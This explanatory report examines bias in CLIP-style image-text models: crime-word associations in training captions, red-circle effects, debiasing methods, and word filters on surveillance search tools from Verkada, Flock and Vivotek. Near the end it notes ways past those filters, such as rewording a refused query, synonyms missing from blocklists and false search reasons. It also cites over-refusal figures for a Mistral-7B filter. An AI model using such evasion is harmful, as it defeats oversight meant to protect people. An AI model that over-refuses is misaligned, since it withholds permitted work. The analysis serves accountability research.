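| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

Middle Eastern people appear with crime words about three times as often as would be expected from their numbers. Among captions that were not neutral, those for Middle Eastern people were also more often negative (40%) than those for men (33%) or women (21%).

Since White people are the largest group in the dataset, more crime captions may accompany White faces than Black ones in absolute numbers. Relative figures are still the better guide to what CLIP learns, because the contrastive objective compares each real pairing with the other texts in the batch. A model that fitted its training data perfectly, with a scale of 100, would satisfy

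100 · s(picture, text) = log( P(picture, text) / ( P(picture) · P(text) ) ) + constant

The fraction is how many times more often the picture and text occur together than they would if unrelated. As a rough illustration, if all crime captions are treated as one text and all the faces in a group as one picture, the fraction is 1.51 for Black people and 0.78 for White people, a difference in similarity of log(1.51/0.78)/100, or about 0.007. If "criminal" and "man" each score 50% on a photograph of a White man, and "man" fits a Black man's photograph equally well, then "criminal" would score 66% on the Black man's photograph and 80% on a Middle Eastern man's. Real models do not fit their data this neatly, but an imbalance of this size could change many top labels.

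The percentages are best treated as approximate. Girrbach and colleagues removed ambiguous words such as "insane", but the list still contains "battery" and "warrant". A caption can also mention a crime without accusing the person pictured, who may be a judge, a victim or an actor. The race classifier may rely partly on clothing, as the gender classifier sometimes did when little of the person was visible. If military dress made the race classifier more likely to choose "Middle Eastern", the 206% would be too high, because words like "terrorist" are probably more common in captions of people in military dress, whoever they are.

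LAION's filter may also have contributed to the imbalance. It kept the image-text pairs that OpenAI's CLIP scored as good matches, so it could have passed on that model's stereotypes. Researchers would need the pairs that LAION threw away to tell how much of the imbalance comes from the web and how much from the filter.

### Predicting CLIP's gender associations

Girrbach and colleagues gave each word two scores to compare the captions with a trained model. The dataset score was the share of pictures showing women, among pictures that showed only women or only men and had the word in their captions. The model score used So-B-IT's measure of association to compare the word's similarity to pictures of women with its similarity to pictures of men.

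They calculated both scores for 2,261 social categories, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", each found in at least 100 captions. They then fitted a straight line to predict the model score from the dataset score. For a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, the line accounted for 57% to 71% of the variation between words, depending on the pictures used for the model score. The highest figure came from pictures in LAION-400M itself. *From Global to Local* (2025) likewise found that the amount of bias measured in CLIP depends on the pictures chosen for the test.

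The pattern held across 12 CLIP models. Similar counts predicted about 64% of the variation in how often the image generator Stable Diffusion produced images of women for each category. Fitting curves instead of straight lines improved the predictions by only one to three percentage points.

A simple count of which words accompany which gender predicts most of CLIP's gender associations. This is strong evidence that captions matter, but it doesn't prove that they cause the associations. Proving that would require training models on the same pictures with different captions, or on a rebalanced selection of image-caption pairs.

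The result is also weaker for crime words. Girrbach and colleagues examined 59 of them separately and found that all but "felony" leaned towards men in both the captions and the model. But the captions poorly predicted which crime words leaned furthest. The researchers attribute this to the small number of words. Another likely reason is that the words nearly all lean the same way, which leaves less variation to predict. Either way, the 57% to 71% range does not apply to "criminal" or "thief" in particular.

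### No result yet for race

The same analysis for race was inconclusive because Girrbach and colleagues found too few captions in which a given word accompanied a picture of someone who was not White. For example, if a word occurs in 200 captions of pictures with people, and a group makes up 2% of the people in the dataset, about four of those pictures would show someone from that group by chance. One or two more or fewer would greatly change the result.

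Captions are therefore a plausible cause of CLIP's racial disparities in crime labels, but nobody has yet measured their effect. The evidence is mostly that captions and models show similar racial patterns. In captions, Black and Middle Eastern people appear with crime words disproportionately often. In So-B-IT's test, OpenCLIP associated "felon" most with Black faces and "terrorist" most with Middle Eastern ones. Models trained on LAION-400M also labelled Black men "criminal" more often than any other men.

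Other results fit less well. White and East Asian people have the same figure in the table, yet the ViT-B/16 trained on these captions labelled 63% of White men "criminal" and 42% of Asian men. The three architectures trained on LAION-400M also gave Black men that label at rates from 12% to 99%, so something other than the captions must have a large effect on the top label. In OpenAI's test, which used a model trained on other data, White faces had the highest crime-related rate, though weak "White" labels may explain that.

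Research on a larger dataset, LAION-5B, has not helped answer this question so far. In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) took about a million links from the dataset's two main parts. Fewer than half of the links still led to a usable picture, and the study analysed 79,902 faces. It found that 50% to 60% of the people appeared White and 57% to just over 70% appeared male, depending on the software and the part of the dataset. The study did not analyse captions or crime words.

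It did find that expression-recognition software labelled men's faces angry more often than women's. The association between men and anger was 0.42 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (the strongest possible). If angry faces often come with crime captions, this could contribute to the link between men and crime, although the software's labels may themselves reflect a stereotype about men. Associations between race and expression were weak and depended partly on which software was used. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues warn that an imbalance in a dataset does not lead straightforwardly to bias in a model.

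### Crime words that were missing from the training captions

A model can also associate a word with a group without having seen the two together. Azizi, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *When Pointing Becomes Profiling*, studied SteerViT, which is not a version of CLIP. It marks the part of a picture that best fits a text such as "the red car". Its makers trained it on 2.3 million short descriptions, none of which contain "criminal", "thief" or "terrorist".

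Azizi and colleagues showed the model grids of four computer-generated people who differed only in race. It chose the Black person 19 percentage points more often for "a criminal" than for "a person", and 23 points more often for "a thief". The increase for "a doctor" was 11 points, so part of the effect applies to any role. Across all the texts, the model chose the Black person 9.2 points more often for crimes than for occupations, with a confidence interval of 1.1 to 17.2. In real photographs, the difference was 2.6 points.

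The text encoder did not place crime words closer to "Black" than it placed occupations, and the image network did not favour Black women in grids of women when the text was switched off. Azizi and colleagues conclude that the association arose in the layers that connect text to pictures. "Thief" might resemble other words that did occur in the descriptions, and those words might have appeared more often with pictures of Black people. Girrbach and colleagues call this second-order transfer but did not measure it. If it matters for CLIP, deleting every caption containing "criminal" would not be enough to remove the association.

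All seven published versions of SteerViT showed the effect, but four other models that locate things from text did not. One of these was CLIPSeg, which is built on CLIP.

### A red circle around a person

Shtedritski, Rupprecht and Vedaldi changed the photographs instead of the words in *What does CLIP know about a red circle?* They had found that drawing a red circle on a picture makes CLIP's similarities depend more on what is inside the circle, which helps locate objects. They then drew circles on pictures of people and repeated their test with plain, "honest" and crime-related labels. The table gives the share of pictures whose top label was crime-related, first without the circle and then with it.

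| Version of CLIP | 1,352 people in everyday photographs | 1,000 computer-generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, higher resolution | 29.8% → 47.9% | 63.9% → 80.9% |
| ViT-L/14 | 28.6% → 54.2% | 57.9% → 67.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 23.9% → 56.0% | 50.2% → 62.9% |
| ViT-B/32 | 22.9% → 46.9% | 14.8% → 29.5% |
| RN50x16 | 43.0% → 46.9% | 52.9% → 47.7% |

The rate rose in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception was RN50x16, a model with a different kind of image encoder, on the computer-generated faces. With ViT-L/14, most of the increase on everyday photographs was matched by a drop in the share of "honest" labels, from 25.0% to 2.7%.

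The largest increase was 32 percentage points, about the same size as the largest decrease in OpenAI's experiment with the label "child" (31 points, for children aged 3 to 9). The models and label lists differ, but changing the picture can evidently affect the classification as much as changing the labels.

Editing the picture is less predictable than adding a label. A mark on the photograph changes its embedding, and therefore its similarity to every label. In an invented example, a photograph has a similarity of 0.245 to "man" and 0.240 to "suspicious person", so "man" ranks first with a probability of 62%. If a circle drawn on the photograph changes these similarities to 0.238 and 0.245, "suspicious person" ranks first with 67%, although the man and the labels are the same. Editing the picture can therefore increase the number of offensive top labels, whereas adding an inoffensive label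 cannot.

Shtedritski and colleagues guess that CLIP's training data included missing-person notices, police footage and similar pictures in which someone had circled a person. They could not check this in OpenAI's full dataset, so they searched 6 million pictures from a public collection that formed part of it. They had a classifier pick the 10,000 most likely to contain drawn marks, looked through those by hand, and found 70 that did. The caption of one described what appeared to be a man carrying a gun.

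At that rate, 400 million pictures would include roughly 4,700 with such marks, or more if the classifier missed some. A developer who spot-checked 10,000 random pictures would have about a one in nine chance of seeing any. If the guess is right, a very small part of the training data can have a large effect on crime labels.

The experiment does not establish that police pictures are the cause. Shtedritski and colleagues compared marks of different shapes and colours for locating parts of animals, but for the crime labels they published results only for the red circle. Testing a blue circle or an arrow would show whether other marks have the same effect. Separate counts for "thief" and "suspicious person" would also help, since news outlets and police circle suspects more often than known thieves.

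A red mark does not lead every model to produce crime words. Girrbach and colleagues drew a red frame around each person in LAION-400M and used a captioning model to describe that person. Only 0.1% to 0.3% of the descriptions contained a crime word, but they did not caption the same pictures without the frame for comparison.

Other additions to a picture can also change CLIP's answer, and one study has linked this effect to captions. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) counted how often pairs of words occur together in training captions. Pasting in a small picture of an object that captions rarely mention with the main object reduced CLIP's accuracy by up to 10%. A similar count for "criminal" could include the things that surround a person in a police photograph, such as a height chart or a name board. Image generators appear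 to have learned this connection. When Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026), in *Physiognomy Revisited*, asked for faces that looked criminal, one model added mugshot backgrounds and booking placards. Placing the 597 people from the Chicago Face Database in front of a garden or an office would show how much the plain background contributes to the rate at which CLIP labels them "criminal".

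## Attempts to make harmful pairings less likely

A developer can try to weaken the match between faces and offensive words by editing the finished embeddings, training the model further, or changing the training data. In each case, the developer does not know which labels users will type, so a method should be judged by whether it also helps with labels that played no part in its design.

Ali, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision*, compared several methods on CLIP and OpenCLIP. They distinguished objective labels, on which most people would agree, from subjective ones. "Wearing glasses" is objective, and they wanted a model to spot glasses equally well in every group. "Genius" is subjective, so they asked only that the model give it to the same share of each group. They measured failure on subjective labels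 as the largest gap between any two groups i and j:

gap = max | share of group i given the label − share of group j given the label |

Each label set had two labels. The sets for gender included "criminal" against "innocent person", and those for race included "terrorist" against "innocent person" and "gorilla" against "person".

### Removing a direction from the embeddings

The most effective method overall was fair PCA, a form of projection. Projection deletes one direction from an embedding and keeps the rest. If a is a direction of length 1 that separates pictures of men from pictures of women, an embedding z becomes

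z′ = z − (z·a) a

where z·a is the amount of z that lies along a. Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, give the version for several directions at once. They put the directions in the columns of a matrix A and multiply z by

P = I − A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ

where I is the matrix that leaves z unchanged.

In an invented two-dimensional example, the first number is the component along the gender direction and the second stands for everything else. A man's photograph is (0.8, 0.6) and a woman's is (−0.8, 0.6). "Criminal" is (0.28, 0.96) and "innocent person" is (−0.6, 0.8). The cosine similarity of the man's photograph to "criminal" is 0.8 × 0.28 + 0.6 × 0.96 = 0.80. Projecting out the gender direction turns both photographs into (0, 0.6), and rescaling them to length 1 gives (0, 1).

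| Photograph | "Criminal" | "Innocent person" | Top label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, before projection | 0.80 | 0.00 | "criminal" |
| Woman, before projection | 0.35 | 0.96 | "innocent person" |
| Either, after projection | 0.96 | 0.80 | "criminal" |

The man and the woman now get the same scores, and both get the label "criminal".

Fair PCA finds the directions from photographs whose group is known, and uses no texts. It chooses the projection so that no weighted sum of the numbers in a picture's embedding correlates with the group. A picture's similarity to a text is such a weighted sum, with the text's numbers as the weights. Apart from the effect of rescaling, every group therefore has the same average similarity to every possible text. This equality applies only to averages, and it holds exactly only for the photographs used to find the projection.

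Fair PCA still worked well on other FairFace photographs. Ali and colleagues tested whether average similarity to "criminal" differed between men and women, using a statistic that grows with the difference. The statistic was 327 for the original CLIP and less than 1 after fair PCA. For "terrorist" across the seven racial groups, it fell from 1,603 to 14, which still indicates a detectable difference. When the researchers used CLIP's predictions of each person's group instead of FairFace's labels, detectable differences remained for both words.

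Groups with equal averages can still be unequally represented among the best matches. Ali and colleagues also searched FairFace for texts such as "engineer" and "terrorist" and looked at the top 100 photographs. The racial group furthest from an equal share was typically off by a factor of about nine before projection and about three afterwards.

Chuang and colleagues took their directions from texts such as "a photo of a male", so they did not have to collect labelled pictures. A handful of texts describes a direction only roughly, and plain projection did not always help. When ViT-L/14 sorted pictures of celebrities by hair colour, projection slightly widened the gap between its average accuracy and its accuracy for the worst-classified combination of gender and hair colour, from 14.9 to 15.9 percentage points.

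They then added a calibration step, which uses pairs such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor" and weakens whatever distinguishes the two texts. This reduced the difference to 10.1 points. But for a classifier they build the pairs from the labels, which CLIP's developer doesn't have. For image generators, whose users can also type anything, Chuang and colleagues calculated one correction from a varied collection of texts and report that it also worked on new ones. That is closer to CLIP's situation, although making generated pictures more varied is a different task from stopping a classifier from labelling a face "criminal".

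### Equal rates and low rates

In the two-dimensional example, projection closed the gap by giving the woman an insulting label that only the man had received before. This result would get a perfect score on the gap measure. So would a model that labels 90% of every group "criminal", while a model that gives the label to 2% of one group and nobody else would score worse.

For labels such as "leader" or "genius", a sensible aim is for the classifier to apply them at equal rates across groups. A portrait is never grounds for labelling someone "criminal" or "gorilla", so for these labels the rate itself matters as well as the difference between groups.

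This problem occurs in the two *DataComp* models. Rates of crime-related labels differed between racial groups by up to 19.9 percentage points in the model trained only on the filtered collection, and by up to 18.5 in the one that also used outside sources. The second model is slightly fairer by the parity measure, but its average rate of crime-related labels across the seven groups was 24%, compared with 13% for the first.

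Ali and colleagues chart the gaps across all their label pairs, so readers can't tell how often "gorilla" outranked "person" for any group. Publishing those rates too would take no extra work, since the gaps are calculated from them.

### What the model loses

Removing the gender direction from a model leaves it unable to distinguish a mother from a father. After fair PCA, the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the image embeddings to identify gender in FairFace fell from 96% to 53%, no better than always answering "man". When the researchers removed race instead, accuracy on race fell from 74% to 19%, about what always naming the largest group would achieve.

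Removing gender information did little harm to performance on other tasks. Accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 63.8%. When Ali and colleagues searched a photo collection using the pictures' own captions, the right picture came first 29% of the time, down from 32%. They regard some of that loss as expected, and perhaps even desirable, because many captions mention gender.

Fair PCA is much more precise than CLIP-clip, an earlier method that deletes entire dimensions from the embedding, starting with those most informative about gender. Deleting half of the 512 dimensions reduced ImageNet accuracy to 40.3%, and a simple classifier could still identify gender 91% of the time.

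With OpenAI's label set, removing race information might increase the rate of crime-related labels, because all 14 ordinary labels name a race. Without that information, "East Asian woman" would fit an East Asian woman little better than "Indian woman" does, so crime-related labels would face weaker competition on every face. Weak "White" labels are a likely reason why so many White faces received crime-related labels. The groups might end up more equal because rates rose for those that had low rates before, such as East Asian people, at 1.3%. This is only a prediction from how labels compete, but a developer could test it in an afternoon.

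An image search can return gender-balanced results without removing gender information. Ali and colleagues ran each search twice, once with "female" added to the text and once with "male", and took half the results from each. This balanced the results better than fair PCA did, and whoever runs the search can do it without changing the model. The method makes sense for a search like "doctor", but a search for "criminal" would still return innocent people, in equal numbers of men and women.

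### Training until groups score alike

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a smaller dataset. *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* (Berg, Hall and colleagues, 2022) describes a light form of it that leaves CLIP's own weights unchanged and adds two trainable embeddings in front of each text. A second network predicted the gender of the person in a photograph from its similarities to texts such as "a photo of a criminal person", and training adjusted the two embeddings to make the predictions fail. Training also used CLIP's usual contrastive objective to preserve the model's general accuracy.

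Training used ten adjectives, including "criminal", "lawful", "smart" and "dumb". The test used those ten and 23 new ones, such as "violent" and "lazy". Measures of gender bias fell by 52% to 65% on average, with almost no loss of accuracy. Berg and colleagues do not separate the training words from the new ones in this average. But if all the words started out about equally biased, removing all bias from the ten training words would have reduced the average by only 30%, so bias must have fallen for the new words too. Several of the new words, such as "stupid" and "noncriminal", are closely related to the training words.

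Ali and colleagues got less reassuring results when they tested the trained version that Berg and colleagues had shared. The statistic for the difference between men and women fell from 3,269 to 385 for "secretary", which was not a training word, but rose from 327 to 453 for "criminal", which was. Ali and colleagues used "criminal" as a noun, which differed slightly from the wording in training. They suspect that this version gave too little weight to removing bias. Whatever the cause, a developer could not have predicted the result for one word from the result for the other.

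FairCLIP, a method from 2024, changes CLIP itself. Its developers wanted to diagnose glaucoma from eye scans equally well for all patients, and they added a penalty to the training objective:

loss = contrastive loss + λ · Σ d(D, D_g)

D is the distribution of similarities between the pictures in a batch and their own captions, and D_g is the same distribution for group g. The function d measures how far apart the two distributions are, the sum runs over the groups, and λ is the weight of the penalty.

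Bakker, Bernardy and colleagues (2025), in *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"*, repeated the work and found that the penalty reduced the distance it targeted but did not make the predictions fairer. The distance between Black patients and all patients fell from 1,503 in the original CLIP to 31. But the share diagnosed with glaucoma differed by 11.8 percentage points between racial groups, compared with 8.8 after ordinary fine-tuning, though results varied so much between runs that the increase means little. FairCLIP's published code also departed from the published formula and selected the model by its score on the test data. Bakker and colleagues corrected both problems and still found no consistent benefit.

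FairCLIP was also tested on gender recognition with the FairFace dataset. A small CLIP model was fine-tuned on 11,000 faces with captions that gave each person's age, race and gender. The gap in predictions between racial groups was 22.7 points after ordinary fine-tuning and 22.4 with FairCLIP balancing for race, a difference well within the variation between runs. The gap between age groups fell from 29.7 to 26.7 points when FairCLIP balanced for age and race together. It was 27.0 when FairCLIP balanced for race alone, so balancing for age as well added little.

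This experiment used no offensive labels, but the formula suggests that the penalty would help little with them, because it compares pictures only with their own captions. Making everyone match a correct description equally well does not directly limit how well anyone matches "thief", unless that word occurs in the captions.

### Balancing the training data

Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, changed the data instead and trained more than 150 models to see what difference it made. Software estimated the gender and occupation that each picture and its text mentioned or showed. The researchers then gave each image-text pair a probability q of staying in the dataset, chosen so that for every listed occupation

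| average of q · (g − ½) · y | ≤ ε

Here g is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, y is 1 if the occupation is present and 0 otherwise, and ε is a small tolerance. If 300 pairs show female nurses and 100 show male nurses, keeping each pair that shows a female nurse with a probability of one third satisfies the condition. A similar condition balances men and women overall. The procedure removed about 10% of the data.

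A test of a SigLIP model trained this way used randomly chosen pictures of one man and one woman, and the model had to pick which was, for example, a nurse. For the occupation with the largest gap, the model trained on unbalanced data chose one gender over the other by about 69% to 31% on FairFace. With balanced data, the split was about 65% to 35%. The test used the same occupations as the balancing, so more than three quarters of the largest gap remained even for labels the developer had anticipated.

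The researchers also tried a longer list of words, balancing gender against related things such as "computer" and "briefcase" in case a model learned to connect pilots with men through machines. This reduced models' bias toward "man" for pictures that had nothing to do with gender. But it made the results for occupations worse, probably because the selection could not satisfy so many conditions at once. A developer who tried to cover an open vocabulary by adding more words would run into the same conflict.

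The timing of the balanced data also matters. Using it for only the last tenth of training strongly affected the general preference for "man". Associations with occupations changed in proportion to how long the model trained on balanced data, so briefly training an existing model on it changes them less. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues recommend balancing the data from the start.

Balancing had a clear advantage over projection because the models could still tell men from women about as well as before. At first, it made general classification more accurate but search less accurate, because the selection had removed pictures of people. Both improved in the SigLIP experiment, which also used stricter quality filters.

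Google adopted these filters for *SigLIP 2*. The original SigLIP, in its L/16 size, matched about 85.5% of pictures of random objects, such as cars, to "men" rather than "women". SigLIP 2 at the same size did so for about 57%. A multilingual version of the original SigLIP was as skewed as the English one, so adding languages doesn't explain the improvement, though Google also changed other parts of the training.

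The filters also targeted links between gender and occupation, but the paper reports no results for those links, or for crime-related and non-human labels. The large improvement is in associations between gendered words and pictures of objects, which are very different from matching the label "criminal" to a face. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues had found this kind of bias the easiest to change.

### Ranking insults below neutral labels

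None of these methods aims to make "criminal" a poor match for everyone. A developer could train for that directly by adding a penalty for every photograph of a person:

penalty = max( 0, s(photo, "criminal") − s(photo, "person") + m )

The penalty is zero once "person" leads by a margin m. With a margin of 0.02, a user who typed only those two labels would see "person" given a probability of at least 88%. The same penalty would work for "gorilla". Because it applies only to photographs of people, it would not directly stop the model from recognising gorillas.

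Training a model to score "person" above "criminal" for faces would also help with many lists that don't contain "person", because any label that scores at least as high as "person" would also outrank "criminal". The matching race label scores higher than "person" for most Black and Asian faces, but for only about half of White faces, so "criminal" could still outrank "White man" for some of the others. A developer would do better to train the model to score "criminal" below even the lowest-scoring ordinary description of each face.

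It is less clear whether the training would carry over to "crook" or "ex-convict". The text encoder may represent them much like "criminal", but Berg and colleagues' results were uneven across the words they used, so this isn't a safe assumption. A developer could test it by training on half of a list of crime words and measuring how often the other half outranks ordinary labels in each group.

Developers can also change the training data. In the idealised model from the previous section, similarity depends on how many times more often a word and a kind of picture occur together than they would by chance. Balancing crime words by race would make that ratio equal for all racial groups. To lower the ratio, the developer would have to delete the captions that pair a crime word with a picture of a person. Deleting crime captions at random would not lower it, because the word would become rarer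 by the same proportion in pictures with and without people.

If 20% of crime captions accompany pictures of faces and the developer deletes 90% of those captions, the share falls to 2.4%, and the similarity between faces and crime words falls by about 0.021. In the first worked example, a drop of 0.02 was enough to change the top label from "criminal" to "Latino man". Real models would probably change less, since SteerViT linked crime words to Black people even though its training descriptions contained none of the words tested.

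Both approaches have drawbacks. A newspaper might use CLIP to search its archive for photographs of a suspect leaving court, and a museum might hold old police portraits with the word "criminal" in their captions. Training that pushes the word away from all faces would make those pictures harder to find. If such captions remained in the training data, the contrastive objective would also keep associating the word with the faces they describe, so the developer would have to decide how much accuracy to give up on those images.

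## Attempts to restrict the labels that users may choose

A company that runs an image-sorting service can block a word from being used as a label without retraining the model, however strongly the model matches that word with faces. Google did this after the best-known case of a harmful match between a label and an image.

### Google Photos without gorillas

In 2015 Jacky Alciné, a software developer, found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend, both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised and stopped the app from labelling anything as a gorilla, according to The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023). Two former employees told the newspaper that the training pictures included too few Black people and that too few staff had tried the feature before its release.

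A Google spokesperson confirmed to WIRED that by 2018 the block also covered "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey". In 2023, New York Times reporters tested the app on 44 pictures of people, animals and objects. Searches found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, although the collection contained all of them. Apple's photo app also failed to find these animals, though searching for "gorilla" returned pictures containing the written word, such as one of Gorilla Tape.

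Blocking the label "gorilla" ensured that Google Photos could no longer apply it to anyone, whatever the person's skin tone or the lighting. No retraining method can guarantee this. A photo app can leave a picture untagged, whereas a single-label classifier would fall back on the next label in its list.

The model could apparently still recognise gorillas. When the reporters showed a gorilla to Google Lens, which searches the web with a picture, it displayed photographs of other gorillas without naming the animal. Google says it has improved its technology with more diverse pictures, but users can't check whether the newer models still confuse Black people with apes, because the block would hide such errors. Blocking a word in one app also doesn't prevent the error in other products. A person who had worked at Google said that its Nest home camera mistook some Black people for animals in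 internal tests years later, and that Google fixed this before release.

As a result, nobody could search for apes or monkeys. Google told the newspaper that the benefit of these labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group, supported removing "gorilla", at least for a while. She argued that people seldom need the label, and that with billions of users even a one-in-a-billion mistake will happen to somebody. This is a good argument for an app that holds family photographs, but it would be a poor one for a wildlife camera, and it is weaker for words that people need often. In WIRED's 2018 test, searches for "black man" and "black woman" returned black-and-white photographs of people of the right gender but any race. Users could not find Black people by the usual words, whether or not Google had blocked those terms.

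The 2023 results may be out of date because the app's search has since changed. Ars Technica's *After complaints, Google will make it easier to disable gen AI search* (2026) describes a new search based on Google's Gemini models, with an option to switch back to the classic version.

Google could block the word for every user because it ran the app and chose its labels. OpenAI has no list of labels to edit, since CLIP's users write their own. It could publish a version that refuses certain words, but people who run CLIP on their own computers could remove the check or keep using the old version.

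### CLIP's model card and its licence

OpenAI gives advice on using CLIP in its model card, the document that describes what the model is for. It puts every deployed use out of scope, commercial or not. It also advises against limited experiments, such as image search in a constrained setting, without thorough testing on "a specific, fixed class taxonomy" (a label set chosen beforehand), and explains that CLIP's performance varies with the label set. OpenAI also rules out surveillance and face recognition, however well the model performs.

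The advice to use a fixed list of labels is consistent with the evidence. Adding "child" to OpenAI's list cut the rate of harmful labels for images of young children by about nine tenths, so test results for one list are a poor guide to another. With a fixed list, testers can try every label on the kind of pictures the system will handle, but users can no longer add categories at will.

CLIP's model card has little legal force. OpenAI released CLIP under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software, provided they keep the copyright notice. The licence does not restrict what the software is used for, so a company that ignores the card does not breach the licence. The card might still matter in a lawsuit, as evidence that the company had been warned. OpenAI could have chosen a licence that restricts use, like the one released with the image generator Stable Diffusion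 in 2022, but it would then have had to find out who was violating the restrictions.

Developers of later models have copied the clause. The Hugging Face model card for PLIP, a version of CLIP for pictures of diseased tissue, repeats it almost word for word, including the phrase "our safety assessment", although OpenAI did the assessment. LAION's cards for its OpenCLIP models also repeat the clause and credit it to OpenAI.

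Surveillance products have used these models despite the warnings. Verkada, which sells security cameras, built a search feature on OpenCLIP. OpenAI had released CLIP's weights along with the card, but a Verkada engineer said in an interview with Stack Overflow (2025) that it never had, and that the company had therefore picked an open version. Facilities Dive reports that Verkada now uses tools from the chipmaker NVIDIA to improve the search, so it may have changed models since.

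### How Verkada filters searches

A Verkada customer types a description, and the software looks for matching people or vehicles in the customer's footage. In a white paper from 2024, Verkada lists the kinds of search it prohibits:

- a person's race, ethnicity, nationality, religion or education
- the names of specific people
- subjective descriptions, such as "attractive" or "wealthy"
- anything a picture cannot show, such as "coolest person in the world"
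- sexual content
- offensive descriptions, such as "dumb person", and slurs that compare people to animals

Verkada's software first compares each search with a list of banned words and phrases. If it finds a match, it rejects the search and hides any results. Verkada also uses OpenAI's moderation service, which checks text for harmful content, and the language model Mistral-7B, which it trained further for this purpose. Administrators can review past searches in a log.

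The company tested its language model against two others. The table restates its figures.

| Filter | Inappropriate searches refused | Appropriate searches refused | Refusals that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B before further training | 87% | 23% | 31% |
| GPT-4 | 67% | 6% | 58% |
| Verkada's version of Mistral-7B | 79% | 1% | 96% |

Verkada says that its version had better precision and recall than both of the others. But the original Mistral-7B caught more of the inappropriate searches, 87% against 79% for Verkada's version. The original also refused almost a quarter of the appropriate searches, which customers would be unlikely to accept. Verkada says it wanted moderation that does not make the feature less usable.

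The figures imply that roughly one test search in nine was inappropriate. Real customers probably make far fewer such searches, which changes what the 96% means. If 10 searches in 1,000 were inappropriate, the filter would refuse 8 of them and about 10 of the 990 harmless ones, so most refusals would be mistakes. The white paper does not explain who judged the test searches or whether Verkada had used the same ones to train the filter, so its performance on new searches could be worse.

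The filter matters more because of how the search chooses its results. Verkada sets the cut-off for each search from the spread of its similarity scores. If the highest scores always pass, a search for "thief" will return somebody even when the word fits everyone badly. Verkada also prefers showing too many matches to showing too few, and leaves customers to discard the wrong ones. A guard can do that for "person with a red bag" by looking for the bag, but has nothing in the picture to check for "thief".

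Yet none of the prohibited categories mentions "thief", "criminal" or "suspicious person". Verkada might refuse these terms because they are offensive or because a picture cannot show them, but its announcement promotes the feature to shops that want to identify shoplifters. The examples in the announcement describe visible things, such as "person holding red vase near front door". The published rules would clearly remove the 14 ordinary labels among the 21 in OpenAI's test, because each names a race, and would probably remove the ape labels too. They might allow the three crime-related labels.

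### Police searches on Flock cameras

Flock Safety supplies cameras to police departments across the United States. According to its product page, *Flock FreeForm*, the company's free-text search finds people in video from descriptions such as "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat" and can alert officers when a match appears. The page doesn't name the underlying model, so the system may work differently from CLIP.

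404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* reports, based on search records, that police have used the feature to look for people at least hundreds of times. One search was for a "heavy-set male with a black and white hat". Others mentioned a person's race or signs of political affiliation.

*Understanding Flock's Testing and Development Program* (Thomas, 2026) sets out Flock's search rules. Slurs, sexual innuendo and people's names produce no results. The post is less clear about searches that might affect freedom of speech, religion or assembly. In one passage, the system warns the officer and, if the officer continues, sends the search to a superior for review. In another, the system must block the search. When a Flock employee demonstrated the filter in Dunwoody, it blocked "Star of David" and allowed "cowboy hat".

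TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered*, which summarises a WIRED investigation, also mentions blocks on some terms for race, ethnicity and religion. The searches by race that 404 Media found may predate those blocks, or the blocks may have failed to stop them.

A demonstration with one blocked search and one allowed search cannot show how often the filter fails. Outsiders would struggle to run a larger test because they don't have access to police accounts, and the filter may not be in the code sent to an officer's browser. WIRED's reporters reconstructed another Flock tool from exposed files, but the files did not show the checks on Flock's servers, according to The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people*.

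Flock applies a separate filter to the reason an officer gives for a licence-plate search. If the reason is connected with immigration enforcement or reproductive care, the search leaves out the camera networks of agencies that have switched the filter on, according to Flock Safety's *Search Safeguards* (2025). An officer could get round the filter by typing a different reason. Flock promises in the same post that the platform does not log prohibited searches, but Thomas writes that Flock permanently logs every search. If prohibited searches are not logged, nobody can count them afterwards.

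Logs also help only if someone reads them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, found license plate searches in which police had typed a slur for Roma people. The searches ran through the systems of thousands of police departments, and EFF found no sign that any department had objected. These searches don't show how well the filter on free-text searches works, because the slurs were not entered as descriptions for the software to match with pictures.

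Flock plans to automate more of this checking. Fortune (2026) reports that by January 2027 all its police customers must use a tool that detects abnormal searching and locks the officer out until an internal review. The ACLU of South Dakota, a civil liberties group, wants an independent evaluation. It argues that without knowing how many officers misuse the system, nobody can tell whether the tool catches 95% of them or 5%.

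### What a word list misses

A list of banned words blocks specific spellings, but a model like CLIP compares embeddings, which can be similar for texts that are spelled differently. Blocking one word therefore leaves its synonyms available. The camera maker Vivotek offers another free-text video search, and its *Overview of AI Hub* contains a long list of forbidden adjectives, including "fat" and "overweight". The list does not include "heavy-set", the word used in the police search above. Searching for that word would probably find many of the same people.

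A language model that judges whole sentences should catch more synonyms than a blocklist does, but a user can reword a refused label and try again. If each new wording had an independent 21% chance of passing Verkada's filter, at least one of three attempts would pass about half the time (1 − 0.79³ ≈ 0.51), and a user who learned from each refusal would need fewer attempts.

Each language that a search accepts needs its own list of banned phrases. In 2024 Verkada's search accepted only languages written in the Latin alphabet, and its list of banned phrases covered only those languages. A newer edition of Verkada's *AI-Powered Search Moderation Policy and FAQ* adds Japanese and Korean to the supported languages and says that the list covers all six. Vivotek's search accepts more than 50 languages, including Arabic and Cherokee, but the forbidden words that Vivotek publishes are all English.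 Vivotek may have unpublished lists in other languages.

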